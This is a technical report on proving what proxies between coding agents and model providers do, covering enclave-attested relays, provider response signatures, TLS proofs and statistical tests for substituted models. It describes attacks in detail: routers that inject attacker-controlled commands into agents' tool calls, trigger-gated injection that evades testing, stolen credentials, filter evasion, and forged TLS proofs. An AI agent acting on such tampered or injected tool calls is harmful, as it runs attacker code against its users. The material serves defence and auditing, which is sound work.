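ArkForge, an outside service, keeps its proofs for one year. Its *Evidence of what your AI agents sent and received* advises customers to store each proof with their own records, because the timestamp and the Rekor entry can still be checked if the company closes.

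## Proving which code the proxy runs

Valid signatures and honest witnesses can't expose a false record that the proxy created. Suppose the model returns one edit, and the proxy replaces it with another and signs the replacement as the model's answer. The signature verifies, a witness countersigns the checkpoint that covers the record, and the bill matches because the provider did answer a call. To rule this out, the reviewer has to know what software was handling the plaintext, and so far she has only the operator's claim about that.

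### Why the operator may need checking

Some operators abuse their position. Liu and colleagues bought access to 28 paid routers from sellers on Taobao, Xianyu and Shopify-hosted shops, and collected 400 free ones from public communities. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (Crosley, 2026) describes how the researchers tested each router. They opened an account and ran a sandboxed coding agent through the router on realistic tasks, such as installing packages and editing files. The sandbox executed every tool call the router returned and monitored network connections, file changes and processes. A separate agent then classified the suspicious cases.

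The researchers counted a router as injecting code only if it rewrote a tool call into a command or dependency that an attacker controlled. They also let the routers carry credentials for Amazon's cloud service, AWS, and the key to an Ethereum wallet, all of which they owned and monitored. They counted an AWS credential only if someone later used it.

| What happened | Paid routers (28) | Free routers (400) |
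|---|---|---|
| Malicious code in a returned tool call | 1 | 8 |
| Injection hidden behind a trigger | 0 | 2 |
| Use of a planted AWS credential | 0 | 17 |
| Theft from the planted Ethereum wallet | 0 | 1 |

One of the two routers with triggers behaved normally for the first 50 requests. The other injected code only when the agent was running commands without asking for approval, and only in projects written in Rust or Go. A buyer who tried either router with twenty requests on a Python project would have found nothing wrong. Testing a router from outside therefore can't prove it is safe, and the count of nine is a minimum even for this sample.

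The rates don't generalize to all proxies, because most of the sample came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and it included no company-run gateways. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, tested 20 relays from a different part of the market and confirmed no injection in 3,332 responses. They sent only harmless, self-contained requests and didn't execute the tool calls, so they could have missed an attack that triggers only in an autonomous session or when a password appears.

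Wu and colleagues did find other problems in the first round of tests. Four relays returned tool calls although the request had disabled them. Five reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API did for the same request. The researchers couldn't tell whether those relays had added hidden text to the prompt or only changed the count. Someone who could read a relay's code, and knew that the relay was running that code, could settle the question.

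Even an honest operator can lose control of a proxy, so a reviewer who trusts the software team completely may still want evidence about its proxy. Liu and colleagues set up badly protected relays as decoys, and other people's traffic soon passed through them, including 440 sessions of OpenAI's coding agent Codex. In 401 of those sessions, the agent ran commands without asking. Crosley describes a flaw in LiteLLM, a proxy that many teams host themselves. The flaw let any logged-in user make the proxy send its provider keys to an address the user chose.

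A filter on the client's side can block some malicious commands, but attackers can evade it. In synthetic tests by Liu and colleagues, a filter that blocked unlisted download sites and unlisted packages stopped all 1,000 attack samples and only 1% of harmless commands. But when the attacker hosted the malicious code on a listed site, or had a harmless-looking command run a script already on the machine, the filter missed every sample. It couldn't detect the tampering because it had no original response to compare the command with. The provider could supply one by signing its responses. Without the provider's help, the remaining option is a proxy whose operator can't change the response.

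### From source code to a live connection

In AEGIS, the enclave-based proxy that Xie and colleagues built, only the code that handles plaintext runs inside the enclave. Logins, account selection and billing stay on the operator's host, the ordinary machine around the enclave.

The enclave's measurement is a hash, so it is useful only to someone who can connect it to source code. With ordinary build tools this can be surprisingly hard. Two people who compile the same source often get slightly different files, because the tools write dates and folder names into them. A reproducible build removes such differences. For source code *s* and a fixed build recipe *R*,

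*m* = Build(*s*, *R*)

gives the same measurement *m* on anyone's machine. AEGIS then connects the source to a particular request in seven steps.

1. The operator builds the enclave image, signs a manifest containing *s*, *R* and *m*, and enters the manifest in a public append-only log.
2. The user, or a coding agent working for the user, reads the source and rebuilds it. If the result is *m*, and the signature and the log's proofs verify, the user pins *m*. From then on, a small program beside the client, called the sidecar, accepts no other measurement.
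3. At the start of each session, the sidecar sends the enclave a fresh nonce.
4. The enclave returns a quote, a document signed by the hardware platform. It contains the measurement, the nonce and a hash of the TLS certificate for this connection.
5. The sidecar checks the quote. Only if every check succeeds does it send the request.
6. The host tells the enclave which provider account to use and supplies its credential. It names the destination by a label, and the enclave looks up the actual address in a table inside its own image.
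7. The enclave forwards the request body unchanged, relays the response unchanged and reports the token counts to the host.

The public log prevents the operator from showing clean source code to auditors while giving one customer a different build. It uses the same inclusion and consistency proofs as a log of exchanges and needs outside witnesses for the same reason.

The checks in step 5 each block a different way to cheat:

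| Check on the quote | What a dishonest operator could do without it |
|---|---|
| The platform's signature is valid | Make up the quote |
| Debugging mode is off | Run the enclave in a mode meant for developers, with weaker protection |
| The measurement equals the pinned one | Load another program, such as one that copies passwords |
| The nonce is the one just sent | Reuse a quote from last month, when the honest program was running |
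| The certificate hash matches this connection | Present a real enclave's quote while a different program receives the plaintext |

Someone verifying a quote by hand can easily leave out the certificate check. If a user downloads a quote from the operator's website and confirms only its signature and measurement, they know that the right program is running in some enclave, but their own connection may end at an ordinary process on the host. AEGIS avoids this by tying the quote to the certificate, and the sidecar then refuses any other certificate for the rest of the session.

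Software updates make this proof harder to maintain because any change to the enclave's code changes the measurement. Keeping billing and logins on the host makes these changes less frequent. When the relay code does change, the user can repeat the audit or accept a new measurement signed with a key they already trust. Accepting the signed measurement is easier, but the user then relies on the key holder's review of the code.

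### What AEGIS guarantees

Xie and colleagues prove that an operator who controls the host can't tell which of two requests a client sent if both have the same request and response lengths, timing, account, provider and token usage. The proof assumes that the hardware keeps the enclave's memory private, runs the program as loaded and never signs a false quote. It also assumes that both TLS connections are secure and that the program reveals nothing else about the request, for example in an error message.

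They also prove that the relay is faithful. The provider receives exactly the body that the client sent, and the client accepts exactly the response that the provider returned. If someone cuts a stream short, the client doesn't mistake it for a complete response. In simplified form, the proof gives this bound:

P(altered message accepted) ≤ P(program doesn't run as loaded) + P(client's connection broken) + P(provider's connection broken).

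All three terms on the right should be tiny. The operator can still make a request fail, but can't get a changed one accepted.

This guarantee matters for the claim about the named model. In one test, the researchers gave the host a different model name from the one in the request, and the enclave still forwarded the original name. The operator could not have changed `large-model` to `small-model` on the way out. The enclave cannot control what the provider does with the name afterwards.

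AEGIS also guarantees that plaintext leaves the enclave only for addresses written into the enclave's image. In the prototype, the host could choose among three permitted combinations of provider and destination. This guarantee relies on the assumptions about the hardware and the connection to the provider, and also on public certificate authorities not issuing a false certificate for a provider's address. It doesn't cover what happens to the plaintext after it reaches a permitted address. One of the prototype's destinations is OpenRouter, which resells access to other companies' models, so plaintext sent there reaches a second proxy. AEGIS could require a quote from that proxy too if it ran in an enclave, but the prototype doesn't do this.

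The proofs assume that the program forwards messages faithfully and keeps their contents from the host. If the source code copied passwords into an error message, the measurement would still verify, but the confidentiality proof would no longer apply.

### What the prototype's tests found

Xie and colleagues tested AEGIS on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves with the four kinds of attack from the router study: rewriting a command, replacing a package name with a lookalike, rewriting only after a trigger, and copying secrets. All four worked against an ordinary proxy and failed against AEGIS, as expected, because the operator's software never receives plaintext to rewrite or copy. The tests of the relay itself are more informative. The researchers sent it tool calls, unusual encodings, very large messages and data split at awkward chunk boundaries, and confirmed that the bytes came out unchanged.

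For a small request, AEGIS added a median of 5.7 ms. The same relay code running as an ordinary process added 3.7 ms, so the enclave and its checks account for 2.0 ms. Larger requests take longer because every byte must be encrypted and carried across extra hops. The added delay was 52 ms at 1 MB and 183 ms at 4 MB, plus 12 ms once per session for the quote. If the coding agent sent 20 requests of 1 MB each in one session, AEGIS would add about 1.05 seconds, roughly the length of one of the study's short model calls.

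The trusted relay has 851 lines of code in five files. By a broader count, AEGIS has 1,236 lines and the closest open-source enclave gateway has 10,434. The difference matters because somebody has to read the code. A programmer could read 851 lines carefully in a day or two, and a user who isn't a programmer could ask a coding agent to read them.

To test whether coding agents can find faults in the relay's code, the researchers planted ten faults, each in a separate copy of a small version of the relay. Codex found eight and Claude Code found all ten, and neither reported a fault in the clean version. One of the faults Codex missed let the host control the model name in the request. With that fault in the image, the operator could have switched the coding agent to a cheaper model, and every check on the quote would still have succeeded.

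Ten faults are too few to say how reliable either auditor is. An auditor that misses a quarter of such faults would still find all ten about 6% of the time. A malicious programmer would also try harder to hide a fault than researchers testing whether it can be found. Xie and colleagues present the result as a pilot and don't claim it establishes a complete audit.

### Checking before sending or after receiving

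Other enclave-based gateways exist, including RedPill, which issues the receipts for some of NanoGPT's traffic. Xie and colleagues class these gateways as ones that the client checks after receiving a response, when the proxy already has the prompt. If the check fails, the client can discard the response, but it can't take back a password or the team's source code. With AEGIS, the proxy never receives the request if the check fails.

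The order also matters for streamed tool calls. A signature over the complete response arrives at the end, and some clients act on a tool call before then. AEGIS carries each chunk inside the verified connection, so the operator can't alter even the first one.

However, only the client can rely on AEGIS's proof. TLS protects messages with secret keys that both ends of the connection share, so the developer's client could use its copy to forge a response that passes the same check. The reviewer therefore can't treat a saved session as proof. Anyone can verify the quote's signature, but it covers only the program, the nonce and the certificate, not the messages, so the developer could show the reviewer a genuine quote with an invented conversation.

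A proxy could offer both kinds of protection if the enclave created its own signing key when it started. The quote would include a hash of the public key, and the enclave would use the private key to sign each exchange:

quote = Sign(platform key, *m* ‖ *H*(enclave's public key))

σ = Sign(enclave's private key, *H*(*q*) ‖ *H*(*r*))

The reviewer would first verify the platform's signature and compare *m* with the measurement of code that she, or someone she trusts, has read. She would then use the enclave's public key to check the exchange. As long as the private key never leaves the enclave, the company can't sign an invented exchange itself, even though it owns the proxy. The sidecar could still check the quote before sending anything.

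The archive would have to hold the quotes as well as the records. An enclave that creates a new key each time it starts needs a new quote each time, and without that quote a verifier can't connect the key that signed a record to the code the enclave ran.

Numbering the records is harder still, because the proxy has to store the count between requests. AEGIS keeps nothing in the enclave between requests, so the host has no old state to restore. If the operator of a proxy that counts records restarted the enclave with an old count, the enclave could issue a second record 41 with different contents. A witness that had already seen a log containing the first record 41 would refuse a log that replaced it with the second.

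### Attesting a gate

AEGIS forwards whatever it receives, including a `git push` that the team's policy forbids. If an operator wants the measurement to cover a gate as well, the gate has to be inside the enclave, and whether the relay guarantee still holds depends on the type of gate.

A gate that only allows or refuses messages preserves the guarantee that everything the client receives as the model's answer came from the provider, because it forwards each message either unchanged or not at all. The gate can also hold a tool call until the call is complete, since a delay doesn't change the bytes. But if the gate writes its refusal in the format of a model's response, the guarantee no longer holds for that response.

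A proxy that rewrites messages cannot guarantee that the provider receives exactly what the client sent. If the proxy masks passwords, for example, the attestation quote establishes only that the masking program ran. A reviewer must then either compare the two versions of each message or trust the masking code, which is longer and harder to audit than a relay. A team that wants a simple guarantee could have the proxy refuse any request that contains a password and leave the masking to the client.

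Even if a gate can only refuse requests, the operator can infer that a request broke a rule when the enclave contacts no provider. An operator who could change the rules at will could search the prompts for any word, without reading them, by adding a rule against that word and watching for refusals. The rules should therefore be part of the measured image. Each policy change then produces a new measurement, so a team that edits its policy every week will need a quick way to review and approve new images.

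*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* describes a working gate with attestation, designed for cases where a developer advertises a safety check but skips or weakens it. The measured wrapper program contains the check and its settings. The developer's agent loads into the enclave afterwards as secret input, so users can verify the check without seeing the agent. The agent's inputs, outputs and tool calls pass through the wrapper, and the hardware signs a new attestation document for each response that needs proof.

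Verification failed in all 10 trials in which the researchers changed a line of the check's code, all 100 in which they changed a byte of the signed document, and all 100 in which they changed the response. Any correct use of hashes and signatures should give this result, so the trials mainly test the implementation.

| Measurement | In the enclave | Ordinary deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Content safety check | 547 ms | 421 ms |
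| Generating a response in the same test | 2,828 ms | 2,050 ms |
| Producing the signed document | 98 ms | None |
| Verifying it | 5 ms | None |
| Rented machine, per hour | $0.192 | $0.0104 |

Across the tests, running in the enclave added roughly 25% to 38% to the time for checks and responses, though individual times varied a lot. The machine cost 18.5 times as much because the whole system had to fit in the enclave's memory, but most software teams could still afford it at about $140 a month. A coding agent that made 20 calls would wait about 2 seconds in total for the signed documents (quotes). An enclave with its own signing key could avoid most of this delay because it would need only one quote each time it started and an ordinary signature for each exchange.

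In this design, the agent runs in the same enclave as the check, but the measurement doesn't cover the agent. An agent that can execute commands there may be able to get around the check, so this weakness matters more for coding agents than for chatbots. The paper suggests loading only prompts and other material that can't execute. A proxy avoids the problem by keeping the agent outside the enclave.

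The enclave ran the content safety check by calling Llama Guard 3, a content classifier, through an outside service, OpenRouter. The signed document therefore established which service the program called but not how that service reached its answer. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) makes the same point about agents in general, that protecting one component doesn't protect the rest. This is another reason to prefer fixed rules for a coding agent's proxy, since a rule against `git push` can run entirely inside the enclave and a reviewer can read it.

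Proof that a check ran is also little evidence that the check works well. In the researchers' tests, the content safety check found 54% of the unsafe messages, and 41% of the messages it flagged were harmless. Because the check's code is public, a malicious developer can also try messages on a private copy until one gets through. The researchers warn against advertising the result as proof of safety.

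### Faulty code, leaked sizes and broken hardware

Reading the source remains the weakest step for most people. Xie and colleagues note that no automatic check can determine what an arbitrary program does, so somebody has to read the relay or prove a limited property of it. Besides the relay's 851 lines, the enclave image contains a software toolkit and a base system, and compilers built all of it. The researchers fix the versions of these parts so that different people can check the same ones. A reviewer with one patch to approve will rely on someone else's audit, and should find out who did the audit and whether it covered the exact measurement in the quote.

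An enclave also doesn't hide the size and timing of messages. Someone who records these during a streamed response can work out the length of each token and use the lengths to reconstruct some of the text. The operator can do this more easily than an outside eavesdropper, because every connection passes through its host and it can use its own accounts to collect known text for comparison. Padding messages to standard sizes inside the enclave would hide their lengths, but AEGIS doesn't do this yet. This is a limited problem for the reviewer, because it can expose the team's code to the operator but doesn't help anyone alter or forge an exchange.

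Attacks on the hardware are more serious for her, because they can undermine the quote itself. In 2025, researchers disclosed TEE.fail and Battering RAM, two attacks that extract secrets from enclaves using a device attached to the machine's memory. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), both exploit the way current server processors encrypt memory, and fixing the cause requires hardware changes. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports that TEE.fail can obtain the complete key that an Intel processor uses to authenticate its quotes. Anyone with that key could run any program and still produce a quote for the audited measurement that passes every check in step 5.

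Both of those attacks require physical access, but *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* also describes one that uses only software. It extracts the secret seed from which an AMD EPYC Milan server processor derives the key that signs its attestation reports. In principle, someone with the seed could forge that processor's reports. The result applies to one generation of processors, so a verifier could refuse reports from that generation.

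The risk of a physical attack depends on who hosts the machine. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's enclave technology, states that the design assumes the host will not attack the machine physically. If the team rents its enclave from a large cloud company, only that company has the access needed for such an attack. If the server is in the team's own office, the reviewer has to trust the team she is trying to check.

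The reviewer may be able to tell from the quote which case applies. AEGIS and Proof-of-Guardrail both ran on Nitro Enclaves, where the quote's signature traces back to Amazon, so a valid quote also indicates an Amazon machine. A signature that traces back to Intel or AMD identifies the maker of the processor, but the machine could be anywhere. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) tries to provide assurance that an enclave is running in a data centre. Until such evidence is common, a reviewer who receives an Intel or AMD quote should confirm the machine's location with the hosting company. If the team hosts the machine itself, she should assume that a determined team with the right equipment could have forged the quote. That risk may be acceptable for a routine bug fix, since few teams would go to such trouble over one failing test.

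## Linking the record to the provider and the model

Every response from a model API includes a field for the model's name, which the proxy records with the rest of the response. If the coding agent's record shows `large-model`, the reviewer can establish that the upstream server, the one the proxy forwarded the request to, put that name in its response. But the server can write `large-model` whatever model it runs. If the server belongs to a reseller, the name is only the reseller's claim that another company ran that model.

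### An audit of unofficial APIs

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs" in *Real Money, Fake Models*. These services sell access to commercial models through their own credentials, get around the providers' regional limits and don't document where they send requests, so buyers have good reason to doubt that they are getting the model named. The researchers searched the code published with 2024 papers from two large AI conferences, ICLR and ACL, for programs that kept an official model name but replaced the provider's address. They then searched GitHub for other programs that used the same addresses. They found 17 services, which 187 papers had used.

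Between September and December 2025, they tested eight models on each of three popular services, for a total of 24 endpoints. They ran the same benchmark questions three times on each endpoint and on the official API. They also ran LLMmap, a fingerprinting tool that sends chosen questions and returns the model in its database with the most similar answers.

LLMmap's closest match was not the model on sale for 11 of the 24 endpoints (45.83%). The largest difference in performance was 47.21 percentage points. The official Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% of the questions in a medical benchmark correctly, while the shadow endpoints sold under that name answered about 37% correctly.

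However, these two results aren't about the same endpoints. LLMmap identified the right model on all three Gemini 2.5 Flash endpoints that did so badly on the medical questions. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the services ran the real model but switched off or reduced its reasoning to save money. If so, the model's name was correct, but buyers got much worse answers than the official API gives.

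The mismatches don't all suggest cheaper substitutes either. In four of the 11 cases, the closest match was a larger or newer model than the one on sale, such as GPT-5 instead of GPT-5 mini. LLMmap also matched two endpoints sold as GPT-5 to GLM-4-9B, a small open model, yet their scores in competition mathematics were only 2 to 8 points below the official GPT-5's. A model that small would be very unlikely to score so high. LLMmap can only match endpoints to models in its database, and both matches were poor, so the endpoints may have run a model that wasn't in it. A failed fingerprint is therefore stronger evidence that an endpoint differs from the official one than it is evidence of which model the endpoint runs.

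Zhang and colleagues audited three services over four months and don't extend the results to the other 14. They excluded official channels and resellers that disclose their routing, such as OpenRouter. Buyers can't avoid the problem by paying more, because price did not predict accuracy. They may not notice it in their work either. Qwen2.5-7B, the apparent substitute for GPT-4o mini on one service, scored within 2 points of it on a set of difficult science questions and 11 points below it in competition mathematics. In the running case, the reviewer can learn very little from the passing test about which model wrote the fix.

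### Signatures from the provider

The most direct way to tie a response to the provider is for the provider to sign it. Luo and colleagues propose a scheme called sign-c, in which the provider signs the executable part of each response.

In one of their tests, which is close to the running case, Claude Code was fixing a bug in Django, a web framework. The model returned an edit that kept a safeguard for untrusted text. The relay, an ordinary proxy that the researchers controlled, changed one function name in that edit. The new function skipped the safeguard, so an attacker could plant scripts in the website's pages. All the unit tests still passed, and the agent reported a verified fix.

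With sign-c, a signing gateway in front of the model reduces each response to its tool calls, in order, and the reason the response ended. Call this reduced form κ(*c*), and the reduced form of the request κ(*q*). The gateway signs

*b* = ⟨*s*, *t*, *H*(κ(*q*)), *H*(κ(*c*))⟩,

where *s* is the session and *t* the turn. A small program beside the agent, called the shim, recomputes *b* from what it sent and received. It releases the tool call only if the two values agree and the signature verifies. In the Django test, the shim discarded the altered edit before Claude Code could apply it.

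The reduced form ignores spacing and the order of fields, so a relay can reformat the JSON without breaking the signature. The session and turn prevent a relay from replaying an old response. A relay could also delete the signature, so the shim needs a list beforehand of which providers sign and with which keys. It can fetch this list from the provider's domain or receive it at installation. If the company that runs the proxy also distributes the shim, the reviewer should get the provider's key herself.

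Luo and colleagues found that checking the signatures added a median of 2.97 ms of work per call, or 0.0167% of the 17.8 seconds that the model typically took. On a two-second response it would be about 0.15%. The shim wrongly rejected none of 694 untampered responses, which is consistent with a true false-rejection rate of up to about 0.4%. But the relay in these tests only reordered fields and changed spacing, so the result doesn't cover relays that reassemble streams or translate between providers' formats, and many gateways do both.

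No provider took part in these tests. The researchers ran their signing gateway on new-api, the same open-source relay on which they staged the attacks. The extra time would probably be similar at a provider, since the computation is the same. However, signing at the relay offers less protection than signing at the provider, because a relay that holds the signing key can sign its own changes. Sign-c has been tested, but reviewers cannot ask for it until a provider holds the key.

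The signature also leaves out the model's prose and the fields that identify the model, so it ties a tool call to the holder of a key. The reviewer would learn which model was involved only if the provider used a separate key for each one. A gate could still refuse a tool call, but it couldn't replace the call with its own message, because the shim would reject the message.

Flores (2026), in *The AIRP Provenance Seal and Serving Register*, proposes a signature that does include the model's name. His Internet-Draft borrows three mechanisms from email:

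- DKIM is a signature that ties a message to the sender's domain. AIRP's version is a "seal" in which the provider signs the response along with the model's name, the time and a hash of the request.
- SPF is a list of the servers that may send mail for a domain. AIRP has a register of the servers that may answer for a provider, with the provider's public keys.
- DMARC is a published policy on what to do with mail that fails these checks. An AIRP provider can declare in its domain records that it seals every response, so that a missing seal counts as a warning.

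A streamed response gets two seals. The first, sent at the start, covers everything except the content, so the client can reject an unregistered key or model before showing any text. The second, sent at the end, covers the content too. The client puts a new random identifier in each request, including retries, and the provider copies it into the seals. The identifier would let a reviewer distinguish two identical requests that an agent sent after an error.

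AIRP signs the exact bytes of the response, whereas sign-c tolerates reformatting. A proxy that rebuilds responses, as NanoGPT does, would break every AIRP seal. If the request's hash doesn't match, the client reports the mismatch but can still accept the response, because proxies often have ordinary reasons to add instructions or tools to a request.

Neither signature prevents a provider from lying. Flores writes that a provider who signs a false model name produces "a cryptographically valid seal carrying a false claim". But the customer then has durable evidence of the claim, which the provider can't later deny. The evidence is most useful if the name is specific. If a provider signs `large-model` and moves that name from one version to the next, the seal proves only that the provider claimed one of those versions had answered. Flores therefore recommends signing the name of a fixed snapshot.

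### Model servers in enclaves

A provider can offer evidence about what it runs by putting the model server in an enclave. Users can then check the server much as they would check an attested proxy, but the evidence must also cover the graphics processor, where most of the model's computation happens.

Cohere, which develops its own models, describes such a service in *Remote Attestation*. An AMD or Intel processor supplies signed measurements of the firmware, the operating system's kernel, the software that runs the model and the rules for its container. The NVIDIA graphics processor supplies evidence about its firmware and driver, and confirms that debugging is off and its protected mode is on. The enclave also creates an encryption key pair and includes the public key in the evidence.

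A program on the customer's side checks all this and encrypts each request with that key, so the servers between it and the enclave carry only ciphertext. This program would be a good place for a signing proxy, because it has the plaintext and has just verified the server. Cohere includes an attestation certificate with every response, and the proxy could store that certificate with its record.

Cohere publishes the source code and builds it reproducibly, but its list of measured items doesn't include the model's weights, the numbers that distinguish one model from another. Measuring the software shows which weights are loaded only if the software checks their hash before loading them. Otherwise the audited server could load a smaller model and report the same name. The reviewer should ask whether the evidence includes a hash of the weights.

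If the model's weights are public, she or someone she trusts can check that hash by computing it from the weights. If they are secret, only the provider can tell her which hash belongs to `large-model`. She could still use the hash to establish that the same weights answered on Tuesday and on Friday, which a signature on the model's name cannot prove.

A proxy can also refuse to use a server that fails these checks. Phala, which sells access to models in enclaves, documents a gateway that works this way:

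1. The gateway, itself in an enclave, verifies the evidence from the model server.
2. It ties the result to the key or certificate of its connection to that server.
3. It forwards the prompt only over that connection. If no suitable server passes, it returns an error and the prompt never leaves the gateway.
4. It notes the check in a signed receipt, which also contains a hash of the request.

If a server fails, the gateway tries only other verified servers. The customer can restrict a request to one verified connection they have already inspected. The gateway reuses verification results for a short time, so a check may be slightly older than the request that relies on it.

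Phala warns that a receipt containing the word "verified" proves nothing until someone checks the receipt's signature and the gateway's own attestation. It also notes that the model name a customer requests may be spelled differently from the name in the server's measured settings. The reviewer's policy should specify whether both names refer to the same model, rather than leaving her software to infer it.

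*VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a model running in an enclave takes 1 to 1.3 times as long as usual. The slowdown is a smaller obstacle than the need for the provider's cooperation. The paper considers changes to the serving systems of large API providers typically infeasible, so evidence from enclaves is mainly available for open models and from providers that sell it as a feature.

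### Proofs about encrypted traffic

A proxy can get evidence that a response came from the provider's server without the provider's help, if it does not read the traffic in transit. The client opens a TLS connection directly to the provider, and the proxy relays the ciphertext and keeps a copy. Afterwards the client gives the proxy the key that decrypts the response, and the proxy decrypts its copy and signs the plaintext. TLS encrypts requests with a different key, so the provider API key in the request stays hidden from the proxy.

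A saved TLS session was useless as proof because the client could forge it, but the client can't change the copy that the proxy received from the provider. The proxy must be sure that it reached the provider's server and must trust that server.

One way to cheat remains, because the client could give the proxy a false key. TLS ciphers combine the message *m* with a keystream, a long string of random-looking bits generated from the key *k*:

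*c* = *m* ⊕ keystream(*k*).

Here ⊕ flips each bit of the message where the keystream has a 1. Suppose the response contains the name `small-model` and the client wants the record to read `large-model`, which also has eleven characters. If the client could choose any keystream, it could pick one that decrypts the same ciphertext to `large-model`.

A real cipher makes this harder, since the keystream comes from a short key and the authentication tag must also match that key. But the tag is designed to stop people who don't know the key, and the client knows it. *Proxying Is Enough*, by Luo, Jia and colleagues, a different group from the designers of sign-c, describes the attack. The client learns the real key *k* as soon as the connection opens. It picks a second key *k*′ and constructs a ciphertext that is valid under both keys but decrypts to a different message under each. It then gets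 the server to send the message that belongs to *k*, and gives the proxy *k*′ instead of *k*.

In their example, the client changes its own bank balance to 10 so that the bank sends the right ciphertext, then produces a false proof that the balance is 1,000. With a language model, the client might get the right ciphertext just by asking the model to repeat some text. The proof is therefore safe only if the encryption commits to a single plaintext, meaning nobody can find two keys that decrypt one ciphertext to two different messages. AES-GCM and ChaCha20-Poly1305, the two ciphers that secure nearly all TLS traffic, don't have this property in general.

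The client could instead prove that its key came from this connection's opening handshake. The proof would have to be zero-knowledge, because revealing the handshake's secret would also expose the request. Such a proof is possible but slow. In earlier work, it took up 90% of the total computation when the proxy could see the response, and 60% when the response also had to stay hidden.

*Proxying Is Enough* avoids that proof for ordinary web traffic. The attacker can choose what a stretch of ciphertext decrypts to under one key, but not under both, so at least one of the messages will contain gibberish. HTTP responses begin with headers in a fixed format, and the paper proves that when the headers are long enough, the chance that both messages fit the format is negligible. The two ciphers then do commit to one plaintext, if the proxy checks the headers. Leaving out the heavier cryptography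 cuts running time by 60–90% in common cases. The client should open a new connection for each exchange, since the revealed key would also decrypt later responses on the old one.

An older approach, used in *DECO* (2019), splits the TLS session key between the client and the verifier, which act together as one end of the connection. The client must commit to the session's data before it receives the verifier's part of the key, so it can't forge the data first. Grigor and colleagues measured a related method, TLSNotary, on real model APIs. They used 500-byte requests and 1 KB responses, and resent the growing conversation with each request.

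| Model | Direct call | Through an enclave proxy | TLSNotary, 1st message | TLSNotary, 32nd message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.18 s | 2.29 s | 3.30 s | 7.30 s |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.59 s | 4.68 s | 5.34 s | 8.86 s |
| Mistral 3B | 0.75 s | 0.76 s | 1.33 s | 5.94 s |

The delay depends on how much text the connection carries, not on the size of the model. By the 32nd message, the conversation had reached about 48 KB, close to the researchers' own notary server's limit of 64 KB in each direction. A public notary allowed 4 KB sent and 16 KB received. A coding agent that sends 100 KB of source code would exceed both servers' limits, and raising a limit increases the set-up time proportionally.

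Proxy-based proofs should scale better. *ORIGO* (Ernstberger, Lauinger and colleagues, 2024) reports 375 times less communication during the session than earlier work, and its published version (2025) describes communication that doesn't grow with the size of the data. Neither result gives the time needed to prove facts about a long model response. *Janus* (Lauinger, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2025) reports that systems that keep the data private still can't verify larger data sets in practice.

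The method also conflicts with most reasons for having a proxy, because a proxy that sees only ciphertext can't gate the traffic or swap in the provider key. *TrustedARI* (2026) rejects proxy-based proofs for routers on similar grounds, because a router has to use access credentials and bill for usage during the call.

An operator could get around this by using two proxies in a row. The team's own proxy would read, gate and record the traffic, then open the TLS connection to the provider. An outside company would run the second proxy, which would relay the ciphertext of that connection, and would later check the response key. The team could no longer invent a response, and the provider would not have to change anything. The outside company would see the responses unless the team used slower proofs to hide them, but it would never see the requests.

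### Statistical tests of a model's identity

None of these proofs can show that a provider signed answers from the wrong model, unless the provider runs attested servers. Anyone can compare the provider's answers with those of the real model without the provider's help.

LLMmap and Model Equality Testing (MET) are two ways to check which model is behind an endpoint. In MET, the tester collects many answers to the same prompts from the suspect endpoint and from a trusted source, and measures how different the two sets are. They then mix the answers, split them at random into two new sets and measure the difference again, repeating this many times. If the original sets differ more than about 95% of the random pairs do, the test rejects the hypothesis that both came from the same source.

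Zhang and colleagues checked both tests on six endpoints of their own, three running the advertised model and three running a substitute.

| Test | Honest endpoint wrongly flagged | Substitute missed |
|---|---|---|
| LLMmap | 3.00% | 5.00% |
| MET | 4.67% | 18.67% |

At these rates, LLMmap would have wrongly flagged fewer than one of 24 honest endpoints on average, so chance can't explain the 11 that failed the audit. But where substitutes are rare, most of its alarms would be false. Six endpoints with known substitutes are also a small, easy sample, and a seller who wanted to pass could choose a substitute that more closely resembles the advertised model.

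A pass is also weak evidence because the tests can't detect a substitute whose answers are close enough to the real model's. The audit found that an endpoint can pass and still perform far worse. A seller can also change models after the test, or use the real model to answer questions that look like a test. The seller could tell LLMmap's questions from a coding agent's requests, which contain long histories and tool definitions. Zhang and colleagues recommend mixing test questions into the traffic daily or every few thousand requests. The proxy can send them from the agent's account and record the answers. If nobody ran such tests while the agent was working, the reviewer can test the endpoint only as it is now.

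Both tests need a trusted source for comparison. The tester can run the weights of an open model, but the only source for a closed model is the provider's official API. The tests can therefore reveal that a reseller is serving a different model, but can't establish that the official API runs the advertised one.

These tests also cannot replace a signature as protection against tampering. In an attack by Luo and colleagues, the relay altered a tool call and then had the same model rewrite the text around it. MET rejected only 54.2% of these responses, because most of the text came from the right model.

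### Matching the evidence to the claim

The reviewer can choose which of these to ask for based on how much of the note she needs to believe. For a routine fix made through a provider's official API, evidence that the provider sent the edit is probably enough. If the team bought access from an undisclosed reseller, she should treat the model's name as unproven.

| Claim | Evidence | Whose cooperation it needs |
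|---|---|---|
| The upstream server reported this model name | The proxy's signed record of the response | The proxy's operator |
| The response came from the provider's server | A record signed by an attested relay that connects only to that server | The operator, who must run the relay in an enclave |
| The response came from the provider's server | A proof about the TLS traffic | The operator and an outside party to carry the ciphertext |
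| The provider issued this tool call | A sign-c signature | The provider, and whoever installs the shim |
| The provider claims that this model wrote this response | An AIRP seal | The provider, whoever keeps the register, and a proxy that leaves the bytes unchanged |
| This server software produced the response | Evidence from the model server's enclave | The provider |
| These exact weights produced the response | The same evidence, if the measured software checks the weights' hash | The provider, who must also publish the hash |
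| The endpoint answers like the named model at the time of the test | LLMmap or MET | None from the endpoint, but the tester needs a trusted source of the real model's answers |

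## What a valid record leaves unproven when the agent controls its client

Suppose every check has succeeded. The signatures verify, a witness has countersigned the log, the proxy runs audited code in a sound enclave, and the provider has signed its responses. The reviewer now knows which messages crossed the proxy. But the developer controls the client, which generated the requests and determined what was done with the responses.

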